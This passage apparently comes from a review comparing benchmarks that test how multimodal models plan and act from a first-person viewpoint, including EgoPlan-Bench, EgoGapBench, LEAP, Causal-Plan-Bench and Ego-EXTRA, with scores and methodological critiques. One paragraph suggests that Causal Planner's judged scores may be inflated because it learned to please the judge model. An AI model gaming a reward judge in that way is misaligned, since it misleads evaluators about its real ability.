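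Much of the evidence suggests that EgoPlan-Bench mainly tests state tracking. The questions supply the steps, and models can learn to answer them without getting much better at writing plans. The developers' training raised the average score on next-step questions from several benchmarks by 26.1 points, but it raised the score on listing steps by only 1.5 points. ACE-Brain-0.7 beats Claude Opus 5.5 on EgoPlan-Bench but writes worse plans on RoboBench.

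The robot experiments in *LADDER* suggest that state tracking may be the hardest part of planning in practice, which would make this criticism less serious. Some of the systems moved on to the next step without checking whether the last one had worked, and between 32.6% and 43.4% of their steps failed because they moved on too early and never went back. Having a multimodal model check the camera image before moving on reduced this to 3.4%.

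The task success rate rose only from 21.7% to 25.0%, because the robot arms still often failed to pick things up. A person wearing smart glasses can usually pick up a cup, so accurate tracking might help them more.

How well a model tracks the state also only partly explains how well it chooses the next step. Seven of the ten models tested separately in *LADDER* tracked the state correctly more than half the time. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest tracking score of these seven but the highest score for naming a valid next step, perhaps because many details in the strict tracking test don't affect what to do next.

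It therefore seems fair to treat EgoPlan-Bench as a test of one important part of planning. For making tea, that part may be most of what an assistant needs, since nearly any current model can list the steps. Long tasks are harder to plan. On RoboBench tasks with three steps or fewer, ACE-Brain-0.7's plans scored 78.4 and Claude Opus 5.5's scored 82.4. On tasks with twelve steps or more, they scored 37.6 and 53.0. EgoPlan-Bench would not reveal this weakness, because it gives models four ready-made options to choose from.

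## EgoGapBench: seeing from a viewpoint versus acting from it

A camera wearer often shares the room with other people. Suppose a friend joins the tea-maker in the kitchen and starts slicing a lemon. If the tea-maker asks what to do next, an assistant should still suggest pouring the water. It has to recognize the lemon and the knife, but also work out that slicing is the friend's job, not the tea-maker's.

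EgoGapBench, a benchmark from July 2026, tests whether multimodal models can choose an action as the person whose view the footage shows. The paper calls this egocentric action selection and argues that it is a separate ability from interpreting first-person footage. If so, a model could do well on comprehension questions about first-person video and still give its user instructions meant for someone else.

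### Adding another person's action to the options

EgoGapBench began with a small experiment on EgoNormia, an existing benchmark about what would be appropriate to do in a first-person scene. The experiment used 543 EgoNormia questions, all with another person in view. It replaced the last of each question's five options, "none of the above", first with an action from a random other video and then with an action from the same scene that wasn't the camera wearer's. The table shows the results in percent.

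| Fifth option | GPT-4o: correct | GPT-4o: chose the fifth option | Gemini 3 Flash: correct | Gemini 3 Flash: chose the fifth option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the above | 56.7 | 11.0 | 66.9 | 2.6 |
| Action from another video | 57.5 | 10.1 | 62.6 | 9.8 |
| Another person's action in the same scene | 42.4 | 35.0 | 32.4 | 51.6 |

The random action made little difference, but Gemini 3 Flash chose the other person's action more than half the time.

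This doesn't yet show that models confuse the wearer with other people. An action from the same scene also fits the setting, while an action from a random video usually doesn't. Gemini might have chosen "slice the lemon" only because the picture contained a lemon. A better comparison would add an action that suits the scene but nobody is performing. Some EgoGapBench questions include such an option.

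### Roles that only one person can hold

Another person's action can also be a good choice for the viewer, such as picking up a second towel when a friend is drying dishes. EgoGapBench avoids such cases by using scenes in which at least two people have distinct roles that nobody else can take over at that moment. The pictures also don't show the viewer's own hands or feet, so a model can't use them to identify the viewer's role.

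Baseball works well for this. Suppose a photograph taken from behind home plate shows a batter swinging and a catcher reaching for the ball. The model has to choose the most appropriate action from these options:

- Swing the bat.
- Catch the pitch.
- Call the pitch a ball or a strike.
- Tag the runner at second base.

The batter and the catcher are already doing the first two. Second base is too far away, and the instructions rule out anything that requires moving or waiting for a turn. That leaves calling the pitch, which is the job of the umpire behind the catcher.

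This example is an illustration, but it has the structure of a four-option question in the benchmark. Two of the wrong options are actions that other people in the picture are performing, and the third is impossible from the viewer's position. Other questions leave out the impossible action and have only three options. With this mix, random guessing scores 30.2%.

EgoGapBench takes its scenes from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. The developers started with 118,287 images and kept those with at least two clearly visible people. They used two multimodal models to look for distinct roles, and limited each type of activity to 50 images so that sports like baseball would not dominate. Two annotators checked the remaining 660 images and agreed on 538. They also judged 2,291 candidate actions for these scenes and accepted 1,168 as right answers. Of these, 767 involve taking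 an active part, like calling the pitch, and 401 do not. Each accepted answer became a separate question, and the developers set aside 73 of the images for training.

### Which wrong answers models choose

One person who had not helped build the benchmark answered 200 questions and got 94.5% right. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, scored 66.1%. The table gives percentages for some of the models. The last column is calculated from the published figures for four-option questions, where two of the three wrong options are other people's actions. Random errors would therefore fall on those two options about 67% of the time.

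| | All questions | Right answer is active | Right answer is not active | Errors that were another person's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 94.5 | 93.2 | 97.1 | 33 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.1 | 50.9 | 94.3 | 63 |
| Gemma 4 | 51.7 | 34.0 | 84.6 | 69 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39.2 | 27.8 | 60.3 | 89 |
| Qwen3.5 | 29.0 | 20.0 | 45.7 | 92 |
| GPT-4o | 26.7 | 12.9 | 52.3 | 91 |
| InternVL2.5 | 16.1 | 17.2 | 14.0 | 95 |
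| Random guessing | 30.2 | 30.1 | 30.2 | 67 |

GPT-5.4 almost matches the human when the right answer is not an active one, but it gets only about half of the questions with active answers right. Those questions matter most for an assistant, which has to tell its user what to do.

EgoGapBench concludes that models systematically favor actions that other people are performing. That fits most of the models well. Qwen3.5, GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 score below chance, which requires a consistent preference for wrong answers, and in more than 90% of their errors they choose another person's action. These models could also choose an action that suited the scene but that nobody was performing, and they rarely did. So actions that fit the setting probably don't fully explain the EgoNormia result.

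The conclusion fits the two best models, GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4, less well. They still make many mistakes, but they choose other people's actions about as often as they would if those mistakes were random. The results on the four-option questions therefore show no sign that either model particularly favors copying someone in the picture.

More reasoning also helped GPT-5.4. The result comes from a medium reasoning setting. At the low setting, the model scored 58.3%, and 77% of its errors were other people's actions.

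### How far can a model get by ruling out other people's actions?

A model could answer many of the questions without taking the viewer's position. In a three-option question, both wrong options are things that visible people are doing, so a model that ruled them out would always be right. In a four-option question, it would still have to choose between the right answer and the impossible one. The chance level implies that about 62% of the questions have three options. A model that ruled out other people's actions perfectly and then guessed would therefore score about 81%, well above GPT-5.4's score.

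The developers added a sentence telling the five open models not to choose an action that another person in the scene is performing. Gemma 4's score rose from 51.7% to 70.6%, and Qwen3.5's from 29.0% to 57.1%.

Gains this large from one sentence suggest that part of the problem is how models interpret the question. Without the rule, some may treat it as a request to describe what is happening in the picture. But EgoGapBench points out that even with the rule, no model comes close to the human. Gemma 4 got 56.2% of the active questions right, compared with 93.2% for the human. A clearer instruction seems to fix some of the errors, but models given the rule still often fail to apply it.

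### Training on first-person data made scores worse

The developers tested whether a model could learn to act from the wearer's viewpoint by training on first-person video. They trained the same five models on 5,272 examples from EgoIT-99K, a set of training dialogues from *EgoLife* (2025). The examples draw on seven first-person collections, including EPIC-KITCHENS and Ego4D. In a separate experiment, the developers trained the original models on EgoGapBench questions about the images they had set aside.

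| Model | Before training | After first-person data | After EgoGapBench questions | No training, but told the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 51.7 | 18.4 | 56.9 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3.5 | 29.0 | 17.4 | 75.2 | 57.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 28.6 | 23.8 | 54.1 | 45.4 |
| InternVL3.5 | 24.1 | 21.7 | 41.3 | 41.9 |
| InternVL2.5 | 16.1 | 9.9 | 38.6 | 24.7 |

First-person data lowered every model's score on EgoGapBench, but their average on the comprehension benchmark EgoThink barely changed, from 0.606 to 0.603 on a scale from 0 to 1. The developers take this as evidence that the two abilities are separate. The models' original scores also support this, since Gemma 4 scored lowest of the five on EgoThink and highest on EgoGapBench.

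The training didn't raise the models' EgoThink scores, which measure understanding of first-person images, so it can't show that understanding can improve while action selection doesn't. The developers also didn't train the models on a similar amount of third-person data, so the harm might not come from the first-person viewpoint. Dialogues about what is happening in a video could teach a model to name the most visible action, whichever camera recorded it, and on EgoGapBench that action is usually someone else's.

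This also isn't a general case against first-person training data, which helped on EgoPlan-Bench in the ACE-Brain-0.7 experiments. But the wrong options in that benchmark come from the wearer's own task, so confusing the wearer with someone else would rarely affect the score. *EgoLife* tested its model, EgoGPT, on EgoPlan-Bench, EgoSchema and EgoThink. None of the three specifically tests whether a model can separate the wearer's role from other people's, so they could easily miss a side effect like this one.

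### What the models learned from EgoGapBench questions

Training on the benchmark's own type of question worked much better, especially for Qwen3.5, whose score rose from 29.0% to 75.2%. On four-option questions, it chose another person's action 14.9% of the time, down from 69.4%, but it chose the impossible action 23.0% of the time, up from 6.3%.

EgoGapBench suggests that training reduced copying without fully teaching the model to act from the given viewpoint. A further calculation supports this. When Qwen3.5 did not choose another person's action on the four-option questions, it picked the right answer over the impossible one 79% of the time before training and 73% afterwards. The other four models' scores also fell slightly, and the human scored 92%.

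A small fall doesn't necessarily mean the models got worse at judging what is possible, because after training this group includes harder questions that they used to get wrong by copying. But there is no sign that they improved. The models seem to have learned to avoid other people's actions, which is roughly the rule that the developers had also given them in one sentence. For Gemma 4, that sentence worked considerably better than the training.

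### Ordinary photographs and an assigned viewpoint

EgoGapBench uses ordinary photographs, not pictures from worn cameras, and its instructions tell the model to imagine that it is physically present and seeing the scene with its own eyes. The model therefore has to infer its role from the camera's apparent position, even though a photographer in the stands with a long lens could take nearly the same baseball picture as an umpire behind the plate. An assistant in smart glasses, by contrast, would usually have information about who the wearer was and footage of what that person had been doing.

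The developers can reply that the pictures and instructions together must be clear enough, because a person who had no part in building the benchmark answered almost every question correctly. This is a reasonable reply, but the evidence is thin because it comes from one person, and the developers had already discarded the 23% of candidate actions on which their two annotators disagreed. The human score shows that the remaining questions are answerable, but it is weaker evidence of how often people would agree on what to do in a typical scene with several people.

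EgoGapBench also tested whether the results depended on the wording by rephrasing the question in the style of EgoPlan-Bench, with "I" instead of "you". Gemma 4 scored 49.4%, and the other four open models scored between 19.4% and 28.2%, so the overall pattern stayed the same. But the new version still began by telling the model to imagine being in the scene, so it tested the phrasing of the question and not the decision to assign a viewpoint to a photograph.

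A second set of images the developers collected from Wikimedia gave similar results. Gemma 4 scored 44.9%, and the others scored between 14.0% and 18.7%, so the failures are probably not peculiar to COCO. However, the set is small, and like COCO it consists of ordinary photographs, so we can't tell from it whether the same thing happens with head-camera video.

EgoGapBench also tests much less than planning. Each question has a single still image and no stated goal, so there is no task progress to follow. In the tea-making scene, it would test only whether a model recognizes that slicing the lemon is someone else's job. It doesn't test whether the model would mistake the friend's goal for the wearer's and start giving advice on lemonade. EgoGapBench leaves that kind of confusion to later work.

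### Telling "my" things from other people's in real video

Two other studies look for similar confusion in footage from worn cameras. *Ego-Grounding for Personalized Question-Answering in Egocentric Videos* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced MyEgo, which has 5,012 questions about 541 first-person videos. The videos average 9.2 minutes and have several people in them. The questions, such as "What color are my game pieces?", are about the wearer's own actions and belongings.

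In one workshop video, the wearer wipes their hands on a red rag and leaves it on a steering wheel. Every model could identify the wearer's rag at that point, but all of them got the same question wrong later, when the rag was out of view and another person had appeared with a similar one.

When models had to answer in their own words, GPT-5 scored highest, at 46.1%. Two people who answered a sample of 300 questions averaged 84.7%. On questions with two options, the open models scored between 53.1% and 56.9%, barely better than guessing. GPT-5 scored 66.4% on these questions, and people scored 95.1%.

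Some of these errors are failures of memory. For about 70% of the questions, the answer appeared more than two seconds before the question. When Xiao and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro frames from around the times of the answer and the question, its accuracy on these questions rose from 40.3% to 51.5%. But memory can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini still got almost half of them wrong. GPT-5 also scored only 51.1% on questions whose answer was still in view or had just been, compared with 84.0% for people.

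Changing the instructions made little difference, unlike in EgoGapBench. Replacing "I" and "my" with "the camera wearer" moved the scores of three open models by at most 1.6 points. This suggests that the models mostly understood whose belongings the question was about but couldn't tell which belongings were the wearer's. Xiao and colleagues do report that models confuse the wearer with people nearby, but they don't say what share of the errors this accounts for. Other mistakes, such as misreading a color, also lower the score.

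*IndEgo* (2025) presented recordings of industrial work such as assembly and repair, including some of two people working together. In one test, models must identify what the camera wearer and the coworker are each doing and what their roles are, for example teacher and student. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 35.2%. It often understood the general task but could not reliably separate the two people's actions, especially when their hands were close together. Hands are often close together in shared work, and worn cameras make the actions harder to separate because they show little of the wearer apart from the hands.

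A second test was closer to choosing an action. A classifier trained on VideoLLaMA3 features predicted what the wearer would do from what the coworker was doing, and was right 42.1% of the time.

Neither score is easy to interpret, because *IndEgo* gives no human result or chance level for these tests. The labels also depend partly on the annotator. For the same moment, one annotator wrote that the wearer was holding a metal bar and another that they were assisting a coworker. The grader, another language model, was supposed to accept answers with the same meaning, but a model could still lose credit for giving one of these descriptions if the answer key had the other.

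### Do newer models still have the problem?

EgoGapBench tested models only up to GPT-5.4, and MyEgo's best model was GPT-5, so neither shows how current models perform. The closest recent evidence is *EgoPass-Bench*, which is about walking. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded 284 short clips with Ray-Ban Meta smart glasses on streets and in parks. They asked models how objects and people were moving and what this meant for the wearer's path. For instance, a cyclist may be coming closer but on a separate track, where they will never get in the wearer's way.

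GPT-6 Astra correctly judged an object's motion in 91.4% of 394 comparisons. For the same objects, it correctly judged how their effect on the camera wearer's path had changed only 66.5% of the time. In 313 comparisons, it correctly identified both the wearer's movement and the object's, but still misjudged the effect on the wearer in 96 of them.

Motion questions are easier to guess, which partly explains the gap between the two kinds of question. Without seeing any images, GPT-5.6 Sol got 78.4% of the motion questions right but only 37.5% of those about the wearer's path. Comparing models with people avoids this problem. On the full set of questions, GPT-6 Astra was within three points of people on motion (91.3% against 94.1%) but 30 points behind on what an object meant for the wearer (49.5% against 79.9%).

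This skill differs from the one EgoGapBench tests, which is telling the wearer's job from another person's. But both require relating what the camera shows to the person wearing it. In real smart-glasses footage, a leading model is still much worse at that than at describing what moves.

Newer models also have trouble with the reverse problem of finding the camera wearer in a picture taken from outside. *Who Is Ego?* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with wearers that can be people, robots or animals. GPT-6 Astra scored about 55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

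## Causal-Plan-Bench and LEAP: writing a plan instead of picking an option

The options in an EgoPlan-Bench question also reveal which objects matter, such as water, milk and a tea bag in a question about tea. Free-text answers remove this hint, as *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) points out, and the order of the options can no longer influence the result.

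A model that is good at picking the right option might therefore still write bad plans. LEAP and Causal-Plan-Bench both test models in the two formats, but their results give very different impressions of how common this problem is.

### LEAP: the same tasks with and without options

*Reinforced Embodied Planning with Verifiable Reward for Real-World Robotic Manipulation* (Bo, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces LEAP, which was built to train and test planners for robots. People used a hand-held gripper with a camera on it to record short skills, such as putting an object into a container. The camera moves with the gripper, so the footage is more like the view from a robot arm than the view from smart glasses. A program then joined separately recorded skills into 12,000 longer tasks, so nobody performed these sequences from start to finish.

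In LEAP, the model gets a request, such as tidying up a desk, and one image from before the first skill. It must write out all the steps. There is no progress to track yet, so LEAP mainly tests whether the model can list the right steps for the objects in the image.

Bo and colleagues also turned the test tasks into 655 multiple-choice questions. They don't state the number of options, so the chance level is unknown. The table shows percentage scores on LEAP-L, the part of LEAP with long sequences. RoboFarseer is a small model that Bo and colleagues trained, and RoboBrain2-32B is an open model for robots.

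| Model | Picking an option | Writing the complete plan |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.9 | 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.1 | Near 0 |
| RoboFarseer | 59.3 | 76 |
| RoboBrain2-32B | 36.8 | 26 |

The first column counts right answers and the second gives partial credit, so RoboFarseer's higher score for writing a plan doesn't mean that the task is easier for it. But the models' ranking also changes between the columns. Gemini 2.5 Pro leads RoboBrain2-32B by 30 points at picking an option and trails it by two at writing a plan. RoboFarseer and RoboBrain2-32B are 50 points apart at writing a plan, although they score within a point of each other on EgoPlan-Bench2.

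### How LEAP scores a plan

The prompt lists nine permitted skills, such as putting an object into a location, and the model may use only those. A program then pairs the steps of the model's plan with the steps of a reference plan. Two paired steps get 0.3 if their verbs match and another 0.7 if their objects and locations match. The program chooses the pairing with the highest total:

score = total similarity of the best pairing / number of steps in the longer plan

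Suppose the reference plan for tea is to put the tea bag into the cup, pick up the kettle and pour into the cup, and pick up the milk and pour into the cup. The formula would give these scores to four other plans:

| The model's plan | Score |
|---|---|
| The same steps in reverse order | 1.00 |
| Dish soap instead of milk | 0.77 |
| First step split into "pick up the tea bag" and "place into the cup" | At most 0.68 |
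| No milk | 0.67 |

The plan with the split step is correct and uses only permitted skills, but it scores lower than the one with soap. The first row shows that the formula also ignores order, which is a bigger problem. LEAP gives full credit for any order, even one that ruins the task, whereas VPA's success rate gives no credit to a plan with two steps swapped, even when the swap is harmless.

The abstract calls the matching "ordered", but the methods section presents tolerance of reordering as an advantage. Bo and colleagues conclude that leading models fail to keep long plans coherent over time. The matching score can't support that conclusion, because it would be the same if a plan's steps were scrambled.

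### Why the leading models scored so low

Much of the drop seems to come from formatting. Bo and colleagues attribute Claude Sonnet 4's near-zero score to answers that didn't follow the required skill format. They then added two worked examples to the prompt on LEAP-U, the part of the benchmark that tests how well plans fit the user's request. The other models' scores improved, and RoboFarseer matched the format or reference exactly 92% of the time. The examples presumably helped the models more with phrasing a plan than with working out its steps.

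RoboFarseer also had a large advantage. Bo and colleagues trained it on LEAP's training tasks, using nearly the same formula for the reward as they used to score the test, plus a penalty of 0.1 for each step too many or too few. It had therefore practiced dividing tasks into steps the way the reference plans do.

RoboFarseer's plans are still useful outside the test. On a real robot arm, they led to complete success in 76% of trials across ten requests, compared with 11% when the arm's controller worked without a planner. Bo and colleagues didn't try Gemini's plans on the arm, which would have helped show whether they were bad plans or good plans in the wrong format.

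LEAP therefore shows that a model that picks options well can still fail to write a plan that a particular robot system can use. This failure matters for a robot with fixed commands, but less for smart glasses, because the wearer would understand "place the bag in the cup" as well as "put the bag into the cup".

### Causal-Plan-Bench: why a step works and what to do if it fails

*Token Predictors Are Not Planners* (Lu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduces Causal-Plan-Bench, a set of 1,200 questions. Most come from first-person video, including EPIC-KITCHENS, Ego4D and footage of factory work, and some come from robot recordings. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol annotated the videos and wrote the questions. Other models filtered the questions, then two human experts reviewed each one, and a lead annotator settled disagreements.

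The questions cover four dimensions, with three question types in each and 100 questions per type. The first two examples in the table are real questions, and the last two apply the benchmark's question types to making tea.

| Dimension | What it tests | Example | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executability | What must be true before an action | Where must a mug and a frying pan be before someone fills the mug and carries it to the pan? | Multiple choice |
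| Effects | What an action changes | After someone covers the pan, what has changed about how the pan, lid and spoon can be used? | Multiple choice |
| Composition | How steps fit together | How does boiling the kettle make the next step possible? | Written answer |
| Robustness | Flawed plans, missing conditions and failures | A plan takes out the tea bag before pouring in the water. Find the error and repair the plan. | Written answer |

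Random guessing would score 25% on the multiple-choice questions, and their wrong options are close to the truth. In the wrong options for the mug question, the mug is still at the far end of the counter, under the neck of the tap instead of the spout, or already full. General knowledge of kitchens helps little in choosing between the options.

GPT-5.6 Sol scores written answers from 0 to 100 by comparing them with a human-verified reference, using detailed rules for each question type. The rules for plan repair, for example, require the model being tested to find the faulty step, name the kind of error and fix it without rewriting the rest. Written answers have no chance level, because a vague answer can earn partial credit.

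Causal-Plan-Bench contains little plan-writing. Only the 100 plan-repair questions, out of 1,200, require a sequence of steps as the answer, and the model starts from a nearly correct one. Lu and colleagues use questions about predicting the next step or several future steps for training, but not in the benchmark.

Many of the questions also test comprehension more than planning. Eight of the 12 question types show a clip of the step they ask about. To say what changed when someone covered a pan, for example, a model mostly has to describe the clip in detail. That knowledge matters for planning, but the model doesn't have to decide what to do.

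### Picking and writing go together here

Lu and colleagues also used the same pipeline to make a million training questions, then trained Causal Planner, a version of the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, on them. The training raised the model's overall score from 33.23 to 45.28, slightly above GPT-6 Astra's 43.04. The table breaks down these results. The separate averages for multiple choice and written answers without images, and the expert averages, are calculated from the published scores for each dimension.

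| | Overall | Multiple choice | Written answers | Plan repair only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 86.97 | 85.83 | 88.10 | – |
| Causal Planner | 45.28 | 46.67 | 43.88 | 41.80 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 43.04 | 43.00 | 43.08 | 39.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.18 | 38.33 | 38.02 | 38.20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.99 | 37.83 | 36.15 | 38.30 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 33.23 | 35.83 | 30.62 | 30.50 |
| Causal Planner, no images | 22.90 | 26.00 | 19.80 | – |
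| GPT-5.6 Sol, no images | 20.07 | 23.67 | 16.47 | – |

It is unclear which models produced two rows of the results. The current version of the paper lists them as GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but an earlier version gives exactly the same scores for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro. The scores are averages over freshly generated answers, so new runs would be unlikely to match them to two decimal places. GPT-6 Astra appears only in the current version.

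In Causal-Plan-Bench, unlike in LEAP, models that are good at picking answers also tend to be good at writing them. Across the 14 models other than Causal Planner, the correlation between the average scores on the two formats is 0.87, or 0.79 without GPT-6 Astra. The formats cover different questions, so their scores aren't directly comparable. But the correlation suggests that LEAP's reversal had more to do with its strict format and RoboFarseer's training than with a general gap between picking and writing.

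Without images, Causal Planner scores 26% on multiple choice, almost exactly chance. This suggests that its gain doesn't come mainly from learning how GPT-5.6 Sol phrases right answers, which it could have done by training on a million questions from the same pipeline. Its written answers without images score about three points higher than those of GPT-5.6 Sol, so familiarity with the style may help a little there.

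Reinforcement learning, the last stage of training, may also have inflated scores. A judge model rewarded Causal Planner's answers to robustness questions, and its robustness score rose from 39.13 to 45.17. The score for effects, which needs no judge, rose by less than a point. Causal Planner may have become better at recovering from failures, or at writing answers that a judge model scores highly. Executability rose by about two points, so at least some of the benefit probably extended beyond judged answers.

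The human result shows that the questions are answerable, but it isn't an independent baseline. The experts came from the group that helped develop the tasks and scoring rules, and only one expert answered each question.

### Do older benchmarks reward plausible wording?

Lu and colleagues say that existing benchmarks favor models that produce plausible text over models that understand what actions require and cause. In their laundry example, a planner might write that someone should collect the clothes, load the machine and start it. This sounds sensible, but it could ruin the clothes because it leaves out checking the pockets and separating the colors.

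This is a fair example of a bad plan, but Lu and colleagues don't show that such plans score well on older benchmarks. The simplest version of their criticism, that models can answer from the text alone, is wrong for EgoPlan-Bench, where models without images score close to chance. EgoPlan-Bench2 also filters out questions that the text gives away.

The criticism applies better to RoboVQA, a benchmark of questions about people and robots doing tasks, with free-text answers. According to *ThinkAct* (2025), a paper on a planning model for robots, RoboVQA is scored with BLEU, a machine-translation measure that counts short runs of words shared with a reference answer. "Fill the cup" and "pour in the water" could describe the same action but share almost no words.

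In the earlier version of Lu and colleagues' paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 33.90 on RoboVQA, far below the 57.17 of the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but it outscored Qwen on both Causal-Plan-Bench and EgoPlan-Bench2. Gemini may have phrased its RoboVQA answers differently from the references. In this case, the free-text RoboVQA looks more sensitive to wording than the multiple-choice EgoPlan-Bench2.

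Across the 15 models other than Causal Planner in that earlier comparison, the correlation between EgoPlan-Bench2 and Causal-Plan-Bench scores is 0.77. A correlation that high would be surprising if older benchmarks measured little more than fluency. Some of it will reflect general ability, since stronger models tend to do better on everything.

Training on the kind of questions in Causal-Plan-Bench also improved Causal Planner's scores on the older benchmarks, by 3.45 points on EgoPlan-Bench2, 4.88 on RoboVQA and 4.60 on Cosmos-Reason1. Its average on the three rose from 53.04 to 57.35, still below Gemini 3.1 Pro's 58.94. These gains are far smaller than the 12 points it gained on Causal-Plan-Bench, so much of what the model learned was specific to that benchmark or to the knowledge it tests. But the gains would be hard to explain if the older benchmarks rewarded only plausible wording.

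A narrower criticism of EgoPlan-Bench2 is more convincing. The benchmark doesn't require models to explain why a step is right or what to do if it fails, so a model could pick "pour in the water" without knowing what would go wrong if the kettle were cold.

### GPT-5.6 Sol as author and judge

GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the questions and reference answers, grades the written answers, and is one of the models tested. It could give higher scores to answers that resemble its own. Lu and colleagues checked for this in two ways.

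Two other models, Qwen3.5-9B and Seed2.1 Pro, first judged the same answers from five models. Each produced nearly the same ranking as GPT-5.6 Sol (a rank correlation of 0.90), and Causal Planner came first every time. The only difference was that GPT-5.6 Sol ranked itself above Seed2.1 Pro, while both other judges put Seed2.1 Pro ahead. Seed2.1 Pro could also have been biased toward its own answers, but Qwen3.5-9B was not among the models tested.

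Changing the judge can't remove every bias, because all three judges used the same questions, reference answers and scoring rules. If a reference answer emphasizes the wrong detail, all three will tend to give higher scores to answers that repeat it.

The other check compared the judge's scores with those of three experts, who independently scored 900 answers, ten from each of 15 models on each of the six written question types. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.82 with the experts' averages. They differed from those averages by 5.6 points on average, and were 3.0 points higher overall.

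That is good agreement for free-text answers, but the disagreements involved the kinds of omission that the benchmark is supposed to detect. The judge sometimes gave too much credit to a repaired plan that left out a condition needed to carry it out, or to a recovery that didn't check whether the problem was fixed. It also missed cases where an answer named the right actions but didn't explain how one made the next possible.

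The checks support broad comparisons, such as Causal Planner's 13-point lead over Qwen3-VL-8B on written answers, but not a ranking of Causal Planner and GPT-6 Astra, which are only 0.8 points apart. The other judges didn't score GPT-6 Astra, and the human study doesn't report whether the judge was equally lenient with every model. Causal Planner's lead on multiple choice is larger, at 3.7 points, but with 600 questions each score has a margin of error of about four points.

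### What written answers gain and lose

A written answer is closer than a multiple-choice answer to what an assistant has to produce. The model must decide which objects and conditions matter, and it can get credit for a good answer that the test designers didn't think of. The experts' written answers scored 88.10, slightly above their multiple-choice score, so the judge can give high scores to good answers written in people's own words.

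But written plans have to be scored. LEAP's formula gives the same plan the same score every time, but it can rate a plan that puts dish soap in tea above a correct one. A model judge should catch that error, but its scores depend on which model is used and how leniently it scores. Multiple choice avoids both problems by limiting the answers the tested model can give.

*Plan-Bench* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a compromise that works for some tasks. Most of its 699 questions about space, time and planning need written answers. Where several answers are valid, the judge also gets a hint that lists acceptable alternatives, such as two steps that can be done in either order. It then marks the answer only as right or wrong. Its decisions matched people's on all 200 answers that Feng and colleagues checked.

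GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.0% on the multi-step planning questions, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max scored 81.7%. These results show that leading models can often write a correct plan when the goal and constraints are clear. The scores aren't comparable with the plan repair scores in Causal-Plan-Bench, which include partial credit and come from different tasks.

The high agreement depends partly on the choice of questions. Feng and colleagues started with more than 2,500 and kept only those that three reviewers accepted. Many of the planning questions also have explicit constraints, such as limits on capacity or routes, which make it easier to list the valid answers. A hint for making tea could state that the milk can go in before or after the bag comes out, but it would be much harder to list every reasonable response to a torn tea bag.

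## Ego-EXTRA, WAGIBench and Pause-and-Think: helping a person in the middle of a task

Most of the planning tests so far, like EgoPlan-Bench, state the goal, and they all stop the video at a moment the designers chose. Someone wearing smart glasses may not tell the assistant their goal or signal when they need help. The tea-maker might just ask "Now what?", or say nothing while pouring cold milk onto a dry tea bag. The assistant then has to work out what they want and whether to speak, as well as give advice they can use.

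### Ego-EXTRA: questions from real trainees

For *Ego-EXTRA*, Ragusa, Mazzamuto and colleagues (2025) recorded 33 trainees doing jobs that were new to them, such as replacing the brake pads on a bike or making a tart. Four experts coached them: a bike shop manager, a bakery manager, a home cook and someone experienced in assembling furniture. Each expert sat in another room, watched the trainee's first-person view on a laptop and talked to them through earbuds. Researchers call this a "Wizard of Oz" setup because a person plays the part of the machine. Like a wearable assistant, the expert could see only what the trainee's camera captured.

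In some sessions, the experts spoke whenever they thought it would help, and they did 82% of the talking. In about three times as many sessions, trainees who already knew the room worked alone and asked for help when they needed it. In these sessions, the experts volunteered advice only to prevent a mistake or a dangerous action.

The recordings total 50 hours. Llama 3.1 405B, an open language model, translated the transcripts into English, picked out the trainees' questions and the experts' answers, and wrote four wrong answers for each question. Crowd workers checked the text, which removed about 25% of the questions, then checked the rest against the video, which removed 28%. That left about 15,000 questions with five options each, so random guessing would get about 20% right.

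The total of 15,000 overstates the variety of the questions. The recordings contain only about 21,900 turns of conversation, many of them replies or remarks, so many of the questions are probably rewordings. In one example from Ragusa and colleagues, a question about taking a drawer apart appears in three wordings, each with two sets of options.

Five language-only models scored between 8.7% and 26.7%, and four video models scored between 10.7% and 33.1%. The lowest scores are well below chance, perhaps because those models often failed to reply with the single number the prompt required. All nine are older open models, so the results are weak evidence of how current systems would perform.

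The experts got 89.7% right on a sample of 217 questions. But they were the same four people who had done the coaching, so they may have recognized their own advice. Their score shows that someone who knows the job can answer most of the questions, though that person may also need to remember the session.

The table shows how the best video model, LLaVA-OneVision, performed with different inputs. Each clip ends when the trainee asks the question, and the model gets eight frames from it.

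| Input besides the question and options | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.6 |
| What people said during the last 5 seconds | 29.3 |
| One frame, from the moment of the question | 25.3 |
| The last 5 seconds of video | 33.1 |
| The last 30 seconds of video | 29.8 |
| The last 5 seconds of video and speech | 36.2 |

A few seconds of talk helped almost as much as a few seconds of video. A longer clip lowered the score, presumably because the eight frames were further apart. In the main test, models therefore get almost no information about the task's progress, while the expert who gave the reference answer had followed the whole session.

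### Next steps or facts?

Ragusa and colleagues sorted the questions into 13 types. The most common is a request for instructions, such as "What do I do now". The next most common are clarifications, such as what color the inside of something is, and comparisons, such as whether to turn a part clockwise or counterclockwise. Every type has more than 800 questions, so requests for instructions make up at most about 36% of the total.

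That figure is only roughly the share of questions about the next step, because the question types overlap. "Which of the two wheels should I remove?" is a question about an object, but the answer determines what the trainee does next. "Which is the disk?" is closer to plain comprehension. Ragusa and colleagues report scores by workplace, not by question type, so a model's overall score doesn't show how well it chooses the next step.

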